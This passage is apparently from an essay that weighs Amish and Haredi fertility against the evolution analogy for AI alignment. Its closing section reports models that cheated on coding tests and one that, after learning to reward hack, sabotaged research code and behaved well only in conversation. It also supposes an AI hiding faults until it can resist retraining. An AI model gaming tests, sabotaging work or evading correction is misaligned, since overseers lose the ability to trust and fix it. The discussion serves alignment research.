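Both the Amish and the Haredim are far above the point at which they would stop growing. The Amish could maintain their numbers even if almost two-thirds of their children left the community, or if they kept their present retention rate and had fewer than half as many children. Using Regev and Miletzky's lower TFR for the Haredim reduces their estimated growth only slightly, to a factor of 2.6 per generation.

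The trends are less reassuring, at least for the Haredim. Cahaner and Malach put their TFR at 7.5 in 2003–05, so it fell by one child per woman in about eighteen years. At that pace, it would reach 2.4 in the 2090s. But Regev and Miletzky find that it was the same in 2023 as in 2020. They calculate that if it stayed at that level, the Haredim would grow from 13 to 23 per cent of Israel's population by 2065. If it averaged 5, their share would be 18 per cent. An earlier, widely used official projection was 32 per cent.

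Stone and colleagues find that Amish fertility has declined very little, if at all, and note that Amish women born in the 1950s also had about six children each. They find signs that some couples in the less strict Amish churches limit their families, but no such signs among farm households without a telephone, who are probably the strictest. At the birth rates in those households, a woman married throughout her fertile years would have about eleven children. If these households retain as large a share of their children as other Amish do, they will make up a growing share of the Amish population.

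### How long the Amish would need

The Young Center estimates that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, it would reach one billion in about 225 years and eight billion, roughly the world's present population, in about 285. Growth in the latest year was only 2.5 per cent, a rate that would double the population every 28 years and bring it to eight billion in about four centuries. Estimates for a single year are rough, so the slowdown may not be real. The Haredim are more numerous and could reach one billion in about 160 years at the 4.2 per cent annual growth that Cahaner and Malach report.

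The commenter who defended the high-fertility reply pointed out that a few centuries is a very short time in evolution, but it is a very long time for a community to keep its customs. Three more doublings would give 3.4 million Amish, or about 1 per cent of the current US population, and finding land for them could be difficult. Farmland is already expensive in the older settlements, and the Amish groups with the fewest farmers also have the smallest families and have the most children leave. The price of farmland may matter less than this suggests, because only a little over a third of the people in Stone and colleagues' Amish samples live on farms, and the average is still six children.

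Haredim are happy to live in cities, so land is less of a constraint, but many of them depend on money from outside the community. Only 54 per cent of Haredi men have jobs, and a third of Haredi families are poor. Cahaner and Malach think more generous state support explains much of the recent growth in the number of men who study religious texts full time. The rest of Israel can help pay for this while Haredim are 14 per cent of the population, but doing so would be much harder if they were the majority.

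### What the children inherit

The high-fertility reply predicts that people will come to want children more than they do now. That prediction holds only if the desire for children is inherited genetically. If large families depend instead on a culture that children can leave, the birth rate could recover without any change in what people are disposed to want.

The twin studies do not settle this, because heritability describes differences within a population. It could be 0.3 among both Danes and the Amish even if the gap between the two groups were entirely cultural. Heritability also changes with circumstances. Among Danish women it was close to zero before the country's birth rate fell, and it reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall, when couples began to have a real choice about family size. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*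 reports that among Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, the correlation between the size of the family they grew up in and the size of their own was only 0.07 to 0.09. These couples did not use birth control, so a stronger or weaker wish for children would have made little difference to how many they had.

Haredi history points strongly to culture. Regev and Miletzky trace the fertility of the Litvaks, the largest Haredi stream, from 3.7 children per woman in 1955 to 7.4 in 2000, then down to 6.6 from 2020 onwards. Collins and Page's equation would predict a rise of less than half a child over the first 45 years. Sephardic Haredi fertility fell from about 7 to 4.9, rose to 6.9 and then fell to 5.3, all within a lifetime. Regev and Miletzky link the rise to the ideal of full-time religious study for men, and the later fall to cuts in child allowances, the cost of housing and women's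 careers.

Shetler and Anderson (2025) found similar evidence among the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio. In *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, they report that the number of children a couple has is related to their neighbors' attitudes. Genes could contribute if like-minded families settle together, but imitation is the simpler explanation.

Selection may be acting on the traits that keep people in a high-fertility group, rather than on the wish for children. Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran argue in *Assortative Mating, Class, and Caste* that selection among the Amish favours "Amishness". Young people decide for themselves whether to join the church, almost nobody joins from outside, and those who leave no longer contribute to the Amish gene pool. Over generations this would favour hard work, respect for authority and attachment to the community.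 Harpending and Cochran note that 18 to 24 per cent used to leave and that 10 to 15 per cent do now, a fall their theory predicts. But departures may also have fallen because the outside world became less appealing to Amish teenagers.

Anderson and a colleague found only 154 people who had joined the Amish in nearly a century. Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* quotes their observation that converts' children have a high risk of leaving. Harpending and Cochran could attribute this to a lack of genes that favor staying, but the children also lack Amish grandparents and cousins, and 154 converts are too few to separate the two explanations.

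If the Amish have inherited a tendency to conform, their fertility will stay high only while their norms favour large families. If their churches came to approve of having three children, people inclined to follow the rules would have three. The model by Kolk and colleagues extends this concern beyond the Amish, because people with no low-fertility examples to copy may have large families whatever they would prefer. Genes for wanting children would then spread mainly through couples who have four or five in places like Seoul, where most of their neighbours have one or none. Collins and Page's figure of 0.3 children per generation is an estimate of that slower process and does not depend on the Amish.

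## Whether a later recovery in fertility would count as alignment

Suppose that, as predicted, the Amish and the Haredim keep having large families, most of their children stay in their communities, and in three centuries their descendants make up most of humanity. According to the high-fertility reply, natural selection will then have corrected a temporary error. Critics would ask who or what it had corrected.

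### Replacing people and changing them

In a hypothetical village of 100 couples, 90 want one child and 10 want six. All of them have the number they want, and their children grow up to want the same number their parents did. The 90 couples have 90 children and the 10 have 60, so the average number of children wanted rises from 1.5 to 3 in one generation without anyone changing their mind.

Natural selection would restore fertility by changing who makes up the population, much as a school can raise its average mark by expelling its weakest pupils without teaching them anything. Soares's claim was about minds that natural selection had already produced, so it would still be true of the city couple however many Amish people there were by 2300.

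Cannell would judge the population as a whole. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that several overlapping mechanisms keep humans reproducing, and that a few people who consciously pursue inclusive genetic fitness serve as a backup, since their genes would spread if the other mechanisms failed too often. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, he adds that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is almost completely misaligned, because averaging over many individuals cancels out their differences.

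He expects the same of AIs, provided there are many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI gives a weight of 0.1 to human welfare and 0.9 to a goal of its own, and that these private goals are unrelated. In the average over *N* AIs, human welfare keeps its weight of 0.1, but the private goals largely cancel, and their combined weight shrinks to about 0.9/√*N*. With 10,000 AIs that is 0.009, less than a tenth of the weight on human welfare. But if a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, they may all share the same private goal, and averaging would then leave its weight at 0.9.

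Cannell accepts that the comparison no longer holds if one AI suddenly takes over the world. He likens this to a medieval person acquiring powerful magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by IGF. A reader asked in the comments about a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising their descendants. Cannell said he would not expect that to succeed. His defence of the human record therefore gives little reassurance about a future in which one AI, or many copies of one, becomes dominant.

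### Large families as another proxy

The descendants of today's large families might not be pursuing fitness either. If Amish and Haredi families are large mainly because of faith and custom, their members want to live by that faith and custom, which happens to spread their genes. If a clinic offered an Amish father a hundred more children, to be raised by strangers outside the church, accepting would add 50 to his IGF score, but he would probably refuse and might be horrified.

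TekhneMakre concedes in the dialogue that women who decide to have a dozen children would mostly count as pursuing IGF, as long as nobody coerced them. The strictest Amish households come close to a dozen, but it is hard to say how free the choice is when leaving a community can mean losing most of one's friends and family. The concession also fits poorly with TekhneMakre's claim that Elon Musk does not count, despite his many children, because he could have had far more by donating sperm. Most Amish parents would not count by that standard either.

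Cannell thinks such tests are too strict, because an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing IGF in every way that matters, even though nobody could have aimed at it by name before 1964. A commenter replied that a motive close to fitness is good enough only if it still produces plenty of fitness once people become powerful. Soares's argument about goals pursued to an extreme gives a reason to doubt that it would.

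Amish customs have produced large families for generations, but partly because the Amish keep so much new technology out of their lives. Their record shows that a community can protect a proxy for fitness from change. It provides little evidence that the proxy would survive that change, because the customs have not been exposed to much of it.

### Whether selection has time

A commenter on Cannell's post argued that natural selection favours people who like having children, so pleasures that distract people from reproduction will eventually stop doing so. Another commenter answered that "The training loop is still running" is no rebuttal if the loop has already produced something that is smarter than the loop, wants other things, changes much faster and is about to escape. The first commenter saw no sign of an imminent escape and expected natural selection to apply even to future AIs. The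 reply was that selection among AIs would be a different process from biological evolution, so humans would have escaped the process that made them.

Even at the faster of their two growth rates, the Amish would need about 285 years, or at least eleven generations, to reach the world's present population. OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-5 in seven years, about a third of one generation.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a more general comparison, estimating that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture takes about 120,000 steps in the time that natural selection takes one. This comparison is rough at best,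 because a brain adjustment and a change in gene frequencies are not the same size, but the gap is so wide that culture would still be much faster even if the estimate were far too high.

Fast cultural change is a problem for the high-fertility reply whatever happens with AI. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) notes that natural selection kept culture in line with reproduction better when culture changed slowly. Monastic Christianity, for example, was very bad for fertility, but it stayed limited in size because it produced few children. Far more people now live in cultures with few children, and new ways of living can spread worldwide within one lifetime.

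People may also stop depending on genes. One of Cannell's commenters suggested that they might rewrite their DNA or move their minds into computers, which could seem perfectly good to them while eliminating their current genes. If most people did this during the next three centuries, natural selection would not have had time to bring their wishes back into line with inclusive fitness. Some groups might refuse, and the Amish seem more likely to than most, but those who refused would be a small minority.

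Cannell again answers that predictions are not evidence. A commenter objected that if a developer's tools showed an AI planning to kill everyone, that would be strong evidence even while everyone was still alive. Cannell agreed that an observed plan would count, but not a forecast of what the AI would do. By that standard, people's stated wish to leave biology behind should also count, but Cannell gives it little weight because opinions from 1900 were a poor guide to 2023. He also hopes for some "decoupling" from reproduction, because the alternative is to be fruitful and multiply forever, and he accepts that this makes him somewhat misaligned if fitness means copies of literal DNA.

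His rule against using predictions is awkward for the high-fertility reply, which is itself a forecast. Under that rule, we have to judge humans on the record to date, which includes an enormous rise in population and a long fall in birth rates, but no recovery led by the Amish or anyone else.

### What continued selection would mean for an AI

A commenter who accepted that natural selection would restore fertility doubted that this was reassuring about AI. Natural selection would raise fertility again without anyone arranging it, but nothing comparable moves an AI towards human ethics. This is a serious weakness in the high-fertility reply.

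Cannell responded that ideas compete too. The people who build AI get their values from thousands of years of cultural evolution, and good methods spread quickly, such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models. But competition among AI designs favours the ones people copy, and people may copy a system because it is honest or because it flatters them. The commenter also pointed out that evolutionary pressure might favour replacing humans with fitter AIs.

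AI companies come closest to continued selection when they withdraw a misbehaving model and release another, much as the Amish couple's descendants would replace the city couple's. They can also retrain the model, which would be like changing what the city couple wanted. Natural selection cannot change what an individual wants, so developers have an advantage here.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that this ordinary process of repair is working. They say models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers get only one try at the version that matters, since an AI must already be safe by the time it can overpower humanity. Barnett and colleagues doubt there is such a sharp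 boundary. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world.

A middle stage would help, but it wouldn't remove the difficulty. So far, developers have only succeeded in repairing systems that could not stop them. In the human case, the city couple can't prevent the correction, because they can't stop the Amish couple from having a seventh child. Retraining an AI requires a developer who notices the fault and still controls the system. It would come too late if the AI concealed the fault until it could refuse to be changed, or if the first serious failure killed the people who would have fixed it.

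### Whether evolution is a guide to AI training

Pope thinks we can learn nothing about AI from the human example. Genes specify a brain that learns, along with reward signals such as sweetness and pain, and people acquire their values by learning during their lives. Modern people have learned in the modern world since they were babies, rather than training on the savannah first. In machine-learning terms, ancestral and modern people are separate training runs, so the differences between them do not show what one trained system does when its circumstances change.

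On this view, a child in an Amish settlement and a child in Seoul are also separate training runs, with similar brains but very different data. A return to large families could then reflect a change in what children learn, and it would be little evidence of whether an AI keeps its goals after training.

Barnett and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, is more precise than natural selection. It adjusts every connection directly, whereas natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that a person has learned. They compare gradient descent to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. For example, about 85 per cent of Amish children join the church, so upbringing is effective but not completely reliable.

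Mowshowitz does not find this comforting, because if values depend on the details of the data and the learning process, developers who keep changing both should expect the values to change too. He also argues that human history must be some evidence. If human abilities had grown gradually and people had consciously pursued fitness, everyone would have counted that as good news about AI.

Pope answered by setting out how evidence works. Let *E* be the sudden growth in human abilities, and let *G* be the hypothesis that a general tendency causes such jumps in AI as well as in evolution. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

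P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | not *G*)

For *E* to be strong evidence, the lower probability has to be close to 0. Pope puts both close to 1, because death erased nearly everything each generation learned until culture began to preserve it, and he thinks the start of that preservation would have caused a jump anyway. The ratio is then 1, and *E* is not evidence either way. If the lower probability were 0.5, the ratio would be 2, which is weak evidence. Pope's explanation is convincing, but putting the ratio at exactly 1 would require great confidence in it.

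Sotala criticises a different part of the comparison. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, he argues that fitness describes how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the favoured traits keep changing. Developers who train an AI to classify pictures can reward the same thing throughout, so the AI should be more likely than humans to do what its training selected for. If he is right, a recovery in fertility would mean that selection was favouring new traits in new conditions, not that humans had returned to an old target.

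One reply to Sotala is that a constant criterion can still produce very general drives. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death led people to eradicate smallpox only once they understood disease, and nothing in earlier behaviour would have suggested how they did it. An AI with equally general drives could also start behaving very differently once it learned enough. But smallpox is a mild example of the danger, since ancient people would have recognised the motive and approved of the work.

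Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to be a close guide. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he instead imagines Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a learning brain and drives such as hunger and pain, tests them in Africa, and then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, people are taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house.

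Byrnes stipulates that human genes do not change appreciably while Ev is away, so nothing replaces the people whose behaviour surprised her, and the high-fertility reply does not apply. He does not think it matters whether Ev would be pleased with the number of humans, because she is fictional and readers can give her any goal that would have led her to the same design. He is concerned that she could not foresee what people would do with their drives, even though she designed every one herself.

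The best reply to Byrnes is that Ev was a careless supervisor who went away for 100,000 years, while AI developers can test a system before release, inspect its workings and monitor it in use. Byrnes takes this reply seriously, especially the point about monitoring. He has less faith in tests before release, because an AI that keeps learning will come up with options that nobody thought to test.

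Pope and others add that it is easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes opposes making a super-plague although he has no idea how to make one, and an AI could likewise learn to oppose things it cannot yet do. He doubts whether that motive would survive years of new ideas.

### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can also test directly what trained models learn from their rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour by real models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human, so they are poor evidence that AIs have alien drives. The behaviours would still be evidence that a model can learn something its developers did not intend.

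In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing the tests on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to do harmful things that the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on the code for their study, it attempted sabotage 12 per cent of the time.

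The developers then tried to correct the model with standard safety training on chat-style prompts. It behaved well in conversation afterwards, but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. Anyone who had only talked to it would have thought the correction had worked. More varied safety training worked, so the failure was not permanent, but the developers had to know to check the model's behavior outside conversation.

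Another, simpler remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat but did not become harmful in other ways. The tests rewarded the same cheats in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what else the model learned. This supports both Soares's view that good performance on a criterion does not determine a system's goals and Pope's view that the details of the learning process matter. The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about the cheats and chose tasks where the cheats would work.
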